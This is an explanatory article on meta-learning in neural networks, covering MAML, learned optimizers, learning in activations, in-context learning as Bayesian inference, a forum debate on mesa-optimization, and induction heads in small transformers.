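# Meta-learning in large models: how systems learn to learn, and whether people can follow what they learned

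## What does it mean for a machine to learn to learn?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the branch of machine learning in which a training process makes a system a better learner. Ordinary training improves a system at one task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs. Meta-learning trains a system across many tasks so that it learns the next one faster, or from fewer examples, than it otherwise would. People write the training process but not always the learning procedure it produces, and a procedure nobody wrote can work well without anyone being able to explain how.

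Most of the field works with neural networks, which are mathematical functions made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Its activations are the values the units take for a particular input, so they change from input to input while the weights normally stay fixed. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The usual method is gradient descent, which computes the gradient (the rate at which the loss would change with each weight), moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Reinforcement learning covers the case where nobody supplies correct answers. An agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them.

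Most large language models today are transformers, neural networks that process their input as a sequence. At each position, a transformer uses an operation called attention to combine information from other positions, giving each a weight that depends on its content.

### Two loops

*Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) describes meta-learning as one learning algorithm improving another. The inner loop takes examples from a single task and returns a model for that task. The outer loop runs the inner loop on many tasks, checks how well the resulting models do, and changes the inner loop so that later models do better. The inner learner is the final learning procedure that the outer loop produces.

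Write $\omega$ for everything the outer loop may adjust, $\mathcal{T}$ for a task, and $p(\mathcal{T})$ for the task distribution, meaning the range of tasks and how often each comes up. The inner loop takes $\omega$ and the task's training examples and returns a trained model $\theta'_{\mathcal{T}}(\omega)$. The outer loop looks for

$$\omega^{*}=\arg\min_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}}\big(\theta'_{\mathcal{T}}(\omega),\,D^{\text{test}}_{\mathcal{T}}\big)\Big].$$

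Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the task's loss, and $D^{\text{test}}_{\mathcal{T}}$ is a set of examples that the inner loop has not seen. The loss is measured only after the inner loop has finished learning, so a system can start out bad at every task and still score well. Memorising the training examples does not help, because the score is computed on other examples. Hospedales and colleagues also point out that the inner loop depends on $\omega$ but cannot change it.

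A case small enough to work by hand may help. Each task is to make the loss $\tfrac12 a\theta^2$ as small as possible, starting from $\theta=1$, where $a$ is 1 in half of the tasks and 3 in the other half. The inner loop may take one gradient step. The gradient is $a\theta$, so the step leads to $\theta' = 1-\omega a$, and the step size $\omega$ is the only thing the outer loop can choose. The average loss after the step is

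$$\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac12(1-\omega)^2+\tfrac32(1-3\omega)^2\Big],$$

which is smallest at $\omega=5/14$, or about 0.36. With that step size the average loss falls from 1 to about 0.11. Now suppose the outer loop had met only tasks with $a=1$. It would have settled on $\omega=1$, which solves every such task in a single step. On a task with $a=3$ the same step overshoots to $\theta'=-2$, and the loss rises from 1.5 to 6. Hospedales and colleagues call this kind of failure meta-overfitting, and they describe it as relatively common, above all where the outer loop has only a few tasks to train on.

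Researchers therefore hold some tasks back from training. In meta-testing, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the outer parameters stay fixed and only the inner loop runs, on a few examples from each unseen task. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) compares the number of examples a transformer needs with the numbers needed by two other learners. The floor for performance is the best learner that sees only the examples of the task at hand, and the ceiling is the best learner that already knows what the tasks have in common.

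### Where the outer loop leaves its result

The inner learner can take the form of a starting point for the weights, an explicit update rule, or a network that learns through its activations while its weights stay fixed. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) describes all three as versions of one two-loop scheme in which the loops differ mainly in speed, with the inner loop changing quickly within a task and the outer loop changing slowly across tasks. The three forms leave quite different amounts for a person to work out afterwards.

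**A starting point.** The best-known method is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. Its inner loop is plain gradient descent, and its outer loop chooses the weights $\theta$ from which that descent begins. For each task $i$ in a batch, the inner loop takes a few examples and makes one step of size $\alpha$:

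$$\theta'_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i(f_\theta).$$

The adapted network $f_{\theta'_i}$ then faces fresh examples of the same task. The outer loop adds up the losses on those examples and moves the original starting point, with a step size $\beta$ of its own, so that the sum would have been lower:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i(f_{\theta'_i}).$$

Since $\theta'_i$ contains a gradient, the outer step involves the gradient of a gradient, which takes extra computation. Dropping that second-order part made little difference. On a test where the network had to sort pictures into five classes after one example of each, accuracy was 48.7% with it and 48.1% without it. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network) reached 28.9%, and guessing would give 20%.

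Finn and colleagues illustrate the method with sine waves. Each task is one wave, with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a phase between 0 and π. The network, which has two hidden layers of 40 units, sees a few points on the wave and must predict its height at any point. After MAML training, five points were enough for a good fit. When all the points lay in one half of the range, the network still predicted the other half roughly correctly, so the starting weights must have encoded something about the periodic shape that all the tasks share. The fit also kept improving with further gradient steps, although the outer loop had optimized the starting weights for performance after only one.

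This involves less learning to learn than it may appear to, because a person wrote the inner algorithm, gradient descent, and the outer loop does not change it. Kirsch observes that methods of this type are very expressive in principle, but in practice they mostly reuse features the network already has and do not discover new ways of learning.

The outer loop can instead learn an **update rule**, the function that turns experience into changes in the weights. The step size in the worked example is about the smallest possible learned update rule, a single number. A small neural network can replace it, receiving each gradient and outputting the step to take, and the outer loop can train that network's weights in the same way. This trained network is called a learned optimizer, and it takes the place of a written formula. Kirsch notes that such a rule is limited in what it can discover because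 it is given the gradient, which is already most of the useful signal. Other designs go further and learn the loss function that produces the gradient, or use a network that outputs another network's weights directly, without a gradient.

**Activations.** In the remaining arrangement, the weights do not change during the inner loop. Suppose the outer loop trains a recurrent network, which carries a set of activations forward from each step to the next, to predict coin flips. Each episode uses a new coin, whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best estimate of that chance is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, so a well-trained network should put it at about 0.67 after three heads in four flips. Its weights are still the same as before the first flip. Everything it has learned about this coin is in the activations, and is lost when the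 next episode resets them.

According to Kirsch, after meta-training, the weights encode the learning algorithm and the activations hold what the algorithm has learned so far. Kirsch counts a network as a learner if its predictions improve as it receives more examples. In an early case from 2001, Sepp Hochreiter trained a recurrent network that learned quadratic functions in this way. In his slides *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, Schmidhuber describes the network's learned procedure as faster than backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients.

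In-context learning, in which a language model improves at a task from material in its prompt, also counts as meta-learning. *When Context Sticks* (2026) traces the two-loop view of it to the work on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In this view, weight training is the outer loop and adaptation to the prompt is the inner loop. The naming is not quite universal. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the pretrained model the inner loop and describe the examples in the prompt as guiding the outer loop.

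### How this differs from transfer learning

Engineers have long used transfer learning, in which a network trained on one set of data is trained a little further on another. This too can make the second task quicker to learn. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on meta-learning since the 1980s and who supervised Kirsch's thesis, insists that true meta-learning is much more than this. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) points out that even a standard network with no memory learns new images faster after training on other images. On his view, the learning algorithm itself has to be open to change, and tuning a few settings of an algorithm that a person wrote is not enough. The learned step size in the worked example would fail this test, and MAML probably would too.

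Hospedales and colleagues use a less strict criterion. In transfer learning, the first round of training optimizes only performance on the first task, and any benefit to later learning is a by-product. In meta-learning, an outer objective measures that benefit, and training optimizes it directly. The sine-wave experiment shows that this difference affects results. Finn and colleagues also trained a network in the ordinary way on the whole range of waves, then fine-tuned it on the same few points with an automatically tuned step size, and it failed badly. During ordinary training, the same input had come with a different answer in nearly every task, so the network settled on a compromise that was a poor starting point for fine-tuning. In some earlier reinforcement learning work, this kind of pretraining had done worse than starting from random weights.

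Others do not distinguish meta-learning from transfer learning. Van Duijn and colleagues treat transfer learning as meta-learning with a single task. Sebastian Thrun's definition from the 1990s requires only that performance on a family of tasks improve with the number of tasks seen. Hospedales and colleagues quote this definition and note that it also covers transfer learning and several other methods.

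An explicit outer objective is the easiest criterion to apply, because one can check for it in the training code. But it would exclude language models, which learn quickly from a prompt even though their basic training only rewards predicting the next piece of text. A definition that includes them has to depend on what training produces. Under that definition, a system has learned to learn if training over many tasks, whether or not it was intended as such, makes the system learn new tasks faster or better.

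### From a 1987 thesis to recursive self-improvement

Hospedales and colleagues date the first appearance of the idea in the literature to 1987, the year of Schmidhuber's diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. In *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) argued that no small set of algorithms could capture learning, and that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. He also wanted the system to improve its strategies for improving strategies. One of his methods applied genetic programming, which evolves computer programs through variation and selection, to genetic programming itself. He acknowledged in the abstract that the results did not show concrete cases of self-reference and that the computers of the time were too weak to make them likely.

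Several groups took up the idea in the following decade. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues searched for biologically plausible learning rules. *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (Schmidhuber, 1993) showed by construction that a network could, in principle, run and improve the algorithm that changes its own weights. The field's standard collection, *Learning to Learn*, appeared in 1998 with an opening chapter by Thrun and Pratt. It included chapters on transfer, multitask learning and lifelong learning, which shows how broadly the term was then used. In a later survey, Vilalta and Drissi took the relevant experience to be knowledge gained from several tasks, whereas ordinary machine learning uses many examples of a single task.

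Meta-learning revived in the 2010s, when deep learning had made large networks practical to train. In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained networks to serve as optimizers, and two other groups trained recurrent networks that learned reinforcement learning tasks through changes in their activations. MAML followed in 2017. Kirsch finds that much of this work produced systems that learned very quickly on tasks similar to their training tasks but did poorly on others, while algorithms written by people tend to work across a wide range of problems.

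In a September 2026 note, Schmidhuber connects this history to "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system improves the means by which it improves itself. He observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are now talking about it. He claims to have published the first concrete algorithms for it in the 1987 thesis, and in the same year what he thinks was the first paper on genetic programming for programs of unlimited size. He credits informal versions of the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about self-improving machines in 1966, and the mathematician Richard Bellman, who wrote about "metapolicies" in 1967.

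Meta-learning and recursive self-improvement are closer in Schmidhuber's account than in most work on meta-learning. Usually, people write the outer loop, and the system cannot change it. A third loop could tune the second, but as Kirsch notes, someone would then have to design the third. Recursive self-improvement in Schmidhuber's sense requires a system that can rewrite its own learning code in any computable way, and a check that keeps only useful changes. MAML lacks both, as does a language model that is only adapting to its prompt.

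### Legible and opaque

According to Kirsch, one reason to have machines find learning procedures is that systems designed by hand cannot go beyond what people can understand and analyse. But a procedure that escapes this limit may be impossible for people to follow.

A learning procedure is *legible* if people can state it and predict its behaviour from that statement, and *opaque* otherwise. Access to the weights does not make a procedure legible, because someone can print every number in a network and still not know what procedure the numbers carry out. Nor does a plausible description, if it gives wrong predictions on untested inputs. Legibility is a matter of degree, and an opaque procedure may become legible once somebody has analysed it.

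The coin-flipping network shows why "opaque" is too vague a description, because a person might fail to follow any of three separate things.

One is the algorithm the network has learned. Suppose that every coin in training had been one of two kinds, landing heads either 20% or 80% of the time, in equal numbers. The best procedure would then be different, depending only on how many more heads than tails have come up. After three heads and one tail, it puts the chance of another head at about 0.76, where the earlier procedure gives 0.67. Nobody can tell from a printout of the weights which procedure a network has learned, but people can find out with a well-chosen test. Two heads in two flips and four heads in six flips both leave heads ahead by two, so the two-coin procedure gives 0.76 in both cases, while the earlier one gives 0.75 for the first and about 0.63 for the second.

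Another is the set of internal quantities that the algorithm tracks. Someone might know that the network in effect counts heads and flips without knowing where in the activations the counts are, or in what form. The counts could be spread over hundreds of units, or combined in some way that works just as well. Conversely, an investigator may find a quantity that rises with every head without knowing how the network uses it.

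The third is what the system has learned on a given occasion, for instance that this particular coin favours heads. Even someone who fully understands the algorithm has to read this from the activations at the time, or work it out from the flips the network saw. This is trivial for a coin, but could be the hardest of the three to establish when the prompt is a hundred thousand words long.

What people can understand about an inner learner depends on where it sits. In MAML, the learning algorithm is ordinary gradient descent, but it is hard to say what the starting weights contain and what a few steps of descent have added to them. With a learned optimizer, people supply the gradients and can watch the weights change, but the rule that connects the two may be obscure. When a network learns in its activations, the information it learns from, the rule it applies and the changes that result can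 all be unknown at once.

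## How does ordinary training put a learning procedure inside a network?

A network can come to learn in its activations without anyone designing it to do so. Ordinary training, with a fixed rule for changing the weights, is enough if the network can carry information from one step to the next and the right answer depends on which task it faces. No single fixed response then does well on every task, so the loss falls only if the outputs depend on what came earlier in the episode. Training therefore favours weights that store evidence about the task in the activations and use it.

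### Learning functions from examples

Early attempts to have neural networks find learning procedures used genetic algorithms, which need too much computation for a network with thousands of weights. *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) used gradient descent instead. The network receives a long run of examples of one function, then of another. At step $j$, it receives an input $x_j$ and the correct answer to the previous example, $f(x_{j-1})$, and must output $f(x_j)$.

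The one-step delay makes this a learning problem. The network can use the previous answer to compute the error in its last prediction and adjust the next one, and the training loss penalises it at every step where it has not yet done so. If the network received the current answer instead, it could copy it straight to the output, and without any answers it could not identify the function.

The hardest tasks were quadratic functions of two variables, with six coefficients drawn at random between −1 and 1. Hochreiter and his co-authors used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose cells can hold a value over many steps. It had 5,373 weights and trained on 128 such functions. The procedure it acquired could approximate a new quadratic function after about 35 examples. On a much easier set of tasks, 14 logical functions of two inputs, the LSTM needed six examples, while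 two older kinds of recurrent network never learned to learn.

The length of the training runs also affected how quickly the procedure learned, although nobody set that speed directly. On another family of functions, runs of 64 examples per function produced a procedure that settled after about 10 examples, while runs of 1,000 produced one that took about 50 but ended up more accurate. In a long run, the errors on the first few examples are a small part of the total, so there is less pressure to learn quickly.

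### Reinforcement learning that produces reinforcement learning

Hochreiter's network received correct answers, but in 2016 two groups tried the same idea with reward as the only feedback. Both started with bandit problems, named after slot machines. An agent has a limited number of pulls to divide among several arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability, and it wants as much reward as possible. It has to try the arms to find out which is best, but every pull of a poor arm leaves one fewer for a better arm.

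Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained an LSTM with 48 units on two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 100 pulls and had a new pair of payout probabilities, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At every step the network received its last action, the last reward and the number of the current pull. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights over 20,000 episodes. The researchers then set the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new episodes. With its weights frozen, the network still explored both arms and moved to the better one. On average it lost less reward than two standard methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, though more than Gittins indices, a method that is optimal for independent arms under certain conditions. (The comparison flatters the network somewhat, since it averages the best 5 of 100 training configurations.)

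The more informative experiments used arms whose payouts were related. In one, the payout probabilities of two arms always added up to one, so a bad result on one arm suggested that the other was better. Networks trained on such problems used this relationship and did about as well as Gittins indices, but they did worse than before when tested on independent arms. Another experiment had eleven arms and five pulls. One arm paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount revealing which arm paid 5. A random pull among the other ten returns 1.4 on average and the informative arm only 0.55, so a learner that always maximized its expected immediate payout would never pull the informative arm. The network learned to pull it first and then use the remaining four pulls on the arm that paid 5, for an average total of 20.55. Thompson sampling and UCB cannot represent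 this connection between arms.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, did much the same with a different recurrent network and a different outer algorithm. Their agent keeps its activations while it works on one problem and loses them when the next begins. The outer loop maximises the total reward collected on each problem. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* points out, this makes exploration worthwhile without anyone having to specify it, because what the agent finds out early helps it collect more reward later. The table gives some of their results, as total reward averaged over 1,000 bandit problems.

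| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins indices | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network performs about as well as the best hand-designed methods on short problems but worse on the longest one, which has 50 arms and 500 pulls. Duan and colleagues note that most of the published methods are designed to perform well in the very long run, which leaves some room to beat them over ten pulls. To find out why the network did worse on the longest problem, they trained the same architecture to imitate recorded choices of the Gittins method, and it then matched that method. The architecture could therefore represent a better procedure than the one reinforcement learning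 had produced.

### Botvinick's three conditions

Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist who led the DeepMind group behind the Wang experiments, took the effect to be a general one that might also occur in brains. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that dopamine, the brain's reward signal, slowly trains the prefrontal cortex until the cortex can learn from reward by itself, through its own activity. They give three conditions that together are sufficient for one learning algorithm to produce another:

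1. The system is a recurrent network, so it has memory, and its inputs include its recent actions and rewards.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its weights.
3. It faces a series of related tasks, not one task.

There is evidence that the first and third matter. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs in their 2016 bandit experiments, performance dropped to chance. They also discuss a maze whose goal moves to a new place in each episode. An agent with memory took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits within the same episode, while a network that saw only the current image did not improve. An agent that trains in a single maze, rather than on many related ones, can store the route in its weights and has no reason to learn how to explore.

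The second condition is narrower than it has to be, since Hochreiter's network learned to learn without rewards. The outer algorithm must improve performance across whole episodes, and prediction error works as well as reward for this.

Calling the three conditions "sufficient" also needs some qualification, because they make a learned learner likely but do not determine how good it will be. Wang and colleagues tested a visual task in which one of two unfamiliar pictures always wins, so a single trial should show which to choose from then on. Even with the best settings and the better of two architectures, only 43% of training runs reached top performance. Sandbrink and Summerfield (2024) report in *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* that standard networks trained on many versions of a betting task did not learn to adapt to how much control they had over the outcome.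 They succeeded once they also had to predict that degree of control.

The inner learner can differ greatly from the algorithm that produced it. In the 2018 paper, the outer algorithm had a learning rate of 0.00005, which people had written into the code. With its weights frozen, the trained network behaved as if it had a learning rate thousands of times larger, which people had to estimate from the network's choices. This rate rose when payouts were changing fast and fell when they were stable.

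### Why the result resembles Bayesian inference

The experiments don't show which procedure a network will acquire. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a general answer for prediction tasks, which a simple coin example illustrates.

Suppose a network has seen ten tosses, seven of them heads, and must state a probability $p$ that the next toss lands heads. The usual penalty is the log loss, which is $-\log p$ if the coin lands heads and $-\log(1-p)$ if it lands tails. Over a long training process, histories with seven heads in ten come up many times, with various coins behind them. If the next toss lands heads in a fraction $q$ of those cases, the average penalty is

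$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p=q$. Training therefore pushes the network's answer towards $q$, and $q$ depends on which coins in the task distribution tend to produce seven heads in ten.

Take again the coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, in equal numbers. A particular sequence of seven heads and three tails has probability $0.8^7\times0.2^3$ with one kind of coin and $0.2^7\times0.8^3$ with the other. The first number is $4^4=256$ times the second. Out of every 257 episodes with this history, then, 256 on average involve an 80% coin and one involves a 20% coin. The next toss lands heads in

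$$256\times0.8+1\times0.2=205$$

of the 257, so the network should answer 205/257, or about 0.798.

When every bias $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the same reasoning, with an integral in place of the count, leads back to the rule $(h+1)/(n+2)$:

$$q=\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{8}(1-\theta)^{3}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{7}(1-\theta)^{3}\,d\theta}=\frac{8}{12}\approx0.667.$$

The ten tosses and the training method are the same in both cases, so the difference between the learning rules comes only from the task distribution. The difference is larger for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the rule for uniformly random coins gives 61/102, or 0.598, and more tosses will bring its estimate closer to 0.6. The two-coin rule gives almost exactly 0.8, and more tosses only bring its estimate closer to 0.8, because it cannot represent a 60% coin.

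What the network approximates in both cases is the Bayes-optimal predictor. This predictor starts with the frequencies of the tasks in training, reweights them by how well each explains the data so far, and averages their predictions:

$$\pi^{*}(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_{\mathcal{T}}P(\mathcal{T}\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid \mathcal{T},x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is everything seen before step $t$. No predictor that doesn't know the task in advance has a lower average log loss. The network never has to calculate the reweighting during training, and nobody tells it which coin it has. Training episodes that share a history already contain the tasks in the right proportions, so the network only has to fit what comes next.

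Ortega and colleagues examined a small LSTM, with 20 cells, trained on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. The best procedure needs only the counts of heads and tails, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads should lead to the same internal state. Plotted in two dimensions, the network's activations formed a grid very like the one that theory predicts. But the loss doesn't require a network to store the counts this way. The researchers add that networks often keep more information than they need, and that training runs with different random starts can end up with different internal organisation. The theory predicts the outputs, but much less about how a network produces them.

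According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), the network must be able to represent the optimal learning procedure, and training must actually reach it. In Duan's experiments with a 50-arm bandit, the network could represent the optimal procedure, but training did not reach it.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, used these same coin distributions to test how far a prompt can change a learned rule. They trained a transformer and an LSTM on uniformly random coins, then placed six extra inputs before the tosses to adapt the networks to new coins. Gradient descent chose these inputs, which did not have to correspond to heads or tails. The best such prefix made both networks optimal for a single coin with a 20% bias. No prefix, even one of length 25, made them optimal for a mixture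 of 20% and 80% coins, but changing the weights did. Evidence can convince an ideal predictor for random coins that a coin has one particular bias, but no amount of evidence can convince it that the bias must be either 20% or 80% and nothing in between. A prompt can therefore change what such a network concludes, but it usually cannot replace the procedure the network uses to reach conclusions.

### From coins to text

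GPT-3 made this kind of learning widely known in 2020. It had 175 billion weights, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and colleagues tested it with no examples in the prompt, with one, and with as many as would fit, without changing the weights. Accuracy rose from 34.2% without examples to 80.4% with them on three-digit addition, and from 64.3% to 71.2% on the trivia test TriviaQA. Larger models in the same family generally gained more from examples. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether the model learned a task from the prompt or recognised one that it had already learned during training.

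OpenAI had not set up a series of tasks, so something in ordinary text must take their place. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed an answer in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model that infers the kind of document early will predict the rest better. The examples in a prompt are then evidence about a hidden concept they share, just as tosses are evidence about a coin. Xie and colleagues proved that this works for an idealised kind of training text, even though a string of examples doesn't look like a normal document. They also reproduced the effect in small transformers and LSTMs trained on artificial text.

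Researchers can test which properties of the text matter by varying them. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Stephanie Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test, using images of handwritten characters in place of words. A transformer was given eight characters with their labels and had to label a ninth. It could either store each character's label in its weights or find the same character among the eight and copy its label. To find out which it did, Chan's team tested it on new characters with arbitrarily assigned labels, where labels stored in the weights would not help.

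In-context learning appeared when the training data were "bursty", meaning that a character that appeared in a sequence tended to appear several times. In the bursty sequences, the character to be labelled had already occurred three times among the eight. Increasing the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 also strengthened in-context learning and weakened memory in the weights. With most distributions the transformer was good at one or the other, but it managed both when a few characters were very common and a great many were rare, roughly as words are in natural language. Recurrent networks of similar size did not learn in context on these data. LSTMs had done so in the experiments of Hochreiter and Wang, so having a memory is evidently not enough, and the architecture has to suit the task.

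The number of distinct training tasks can also determine what kind of learner results. Allan Raventós and colleagues, in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), trained transformers on linear regression problems. Each task was a hidden list of eight coefficients, and the prompt held up to 16 examples of inputs with noisy outputs. The researchers drew the tasks from a fixed pool and varied its size from a few to about a million. With a small pool, the transformer behaved like the Bayes-optimal predictor for that pool. It inferred which of the pool's tasks fitted the examples, and it did badly on tasks from outside the pool. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the transformer's predictions came close to those of ridge regression, a standard method that suits all possible coefficient lists, and it solved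 new tasks about as well as old ones.

This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest Bayesian account. A predictor that was optimal for the training distribution would have kept choosing from the pool, however large it was, and would have had a lower training loss. The transformer instead learned a broader rule that nothing in the loss favoured, and it was a better learner because it fell short of the optimum. The Bayesian account still describes the behaviour well, but only if we assume the network acts as though it had been trained on a wider range of tasks than it was.

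In-context learning can also disappear with further training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained transformers on data like Chan's for much longer than usual. The ability appeared, peaked and then faded as the networks came to rely on labels stored in their weights, even as the training loss kept falling. A penalty on large weights made the ability last longer. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that a hybrid strategy replaced it. The network uses a memorised link between character and label, but only if the label also appears in the context. The two strategies compete, but they share parts of the network, and the slower hybrid helps the faster in-context learning to emerge.

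So neither the final loss nor an early test reliably shows whether a network learns in context. These results all come from small models trained on artificial data. Genewein and colleagues think the Bayesian view is a plausible idealisation of the largest models too, but that such models may depart from it because of limited data, limited capacity, imperfect training, and prompts unlike anything in the training text. Also, nobody can write down the task distribution of a language model's training text, whereas for a coin, that distribution gives the learning rule to three decimal places.

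### Is it learning, or only conditioning on observations?

In 2020 Adam Scholl summarised Botvinick's work in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety. Scholl was alarmed that a second learning algorithm had appeared in a system whose designers were not looking for one. He considered it a fairly clear case of mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself carries out optimization.

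Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this was "extremely basic RL theory". In a bandit problem, the agent cannot see which arm is best, so any good policy has to depend on past rewards. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies. Anyone who accepted both points would have predicted the result and had no reason to become more worried when they saw it. A policy that depends on its history sounds like a discovery only because researchers have long studied bandits and call the standard solutions "learning algorithms".

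Scholl answered that the DeepMind researchers had been surprised too, although most of them had published in machine learning before. Shah had no explanation for that. But he and Scholl disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Shah was content to describe the system as a separate learning algorithm or as conditioning on observations, and to say that the learning took place in the activations. The coin example supports this, since adding one to a count of heads is conditioning on an observation and is also all that learning about a coin involves.

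The main disagreement was over how much good behaviour reveals about the procedure behind it. One commenter suggested that a network could do well on the picture task with a crude rule, such as usually choosing the picture that had brought the best rewards over the last ten steps and occasionally picking at random. Another replied, citing Ortega's paper among others, that these networks track the quantities an ideal Bayesian learner would need. Shah thought that behavioural results alone cannot show whether a network searches through possible actions or has merely stored what to do.

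Wang and colleagues had run into this problem in 2016. In one of their tasks, the first choice usually, but not always, leads to a particular second stage, and only one of the two second stages gives a good reward. The network's choices showed a pattern that neuroscientists take as a sign of planning with an internal model of the task, though its training algorithm used no such model. Scholl read this as evidence of search. Wang and colleagues suspected something simpler, since a system that does no planning can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation in the right way. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, did find different procedures behind equal scores. Their best network matched human performance on bandits whose rewards drift over time, but the human players tended to seek out arms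 they were unsure about, while the networks did not.

Freezing a model's weights does not freeze its behaviour, and testing it once does not show what it will do after reading something new, whether we call the process "learning" or "conditioning". But it does matter which procedure the network uses, because procedures that agree on every training episode can give different answers afterwards. Suppose a network is trained on episodes of ten coin tosses. Before the last toss, it could have seen any of 1,023 histories, from no tosses to nine. It could in principle store an answer for each history, or it could count heads and tails, and its answers on those histories would be the same either way. At the fiftieth toss, a network that counts may still be right, but one that stores answers has none for a history that long. The worry about mesa-optimization also depends on which procedure the network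 runs internally.

In the 2018 experiments, 37% of the network's units tracked how quickly the payouts were changing, which a learner would need to know to adjust its learning rate. Finding out whether the network used those units for that purpose requires altering them and observing the effect on its choices.

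## What algorithm does a small transformer run on the examples in its prompt?

The best-understood inner learners are in transformers small enough for researchers to alter piece by piece. Even in these, how much a study establishes depends on the kind of evidence it uses. A *construction* is a set of weights, worked out by hand, that would make a network run a particular algorithm. It proves that the architecture can implement the algorithm, but training may produce different weights. A *match in behaviour* means that a trained network gives nearly the same answers as a known algorithm. A *probe* is a small separate model that researchers train to read some quantity from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. In a *causal intervention*, researchers change or remove part of the network and measure the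 effect on its output.

Most of these studies concern attention heads, the units that carry out attention. Several heads work side by side in each layer. At every position, a head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the current position's query with the key at each position so far to get a score for each. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. Most transformers also contain feedforward blocks, which process each position separately.

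### A circuit that copies

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. Two attention heads in successive layers are enough to predict "Dursley". The first head copies information about each word into the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before it. The second head uses the current word, "Mrs", as its query, so it attends most to positions that record "Mrs" as the previous word. It then raises the probability of the word at that position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls the second head an induction head.

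The rule is the same whatever the two words are, so it also works on sequences that never occurred in training. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, define an induction head by this ability. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and make that token more likely. The rule also causes predictable mistakes. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models that had acquired induction heads were better than before at completing "Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

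Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 nats (log loss with natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it had jumped to about 0.4, where it stayed. It was about the same for models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads appeared in the same short window. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the jump, as expected if the circuit needs two layers.

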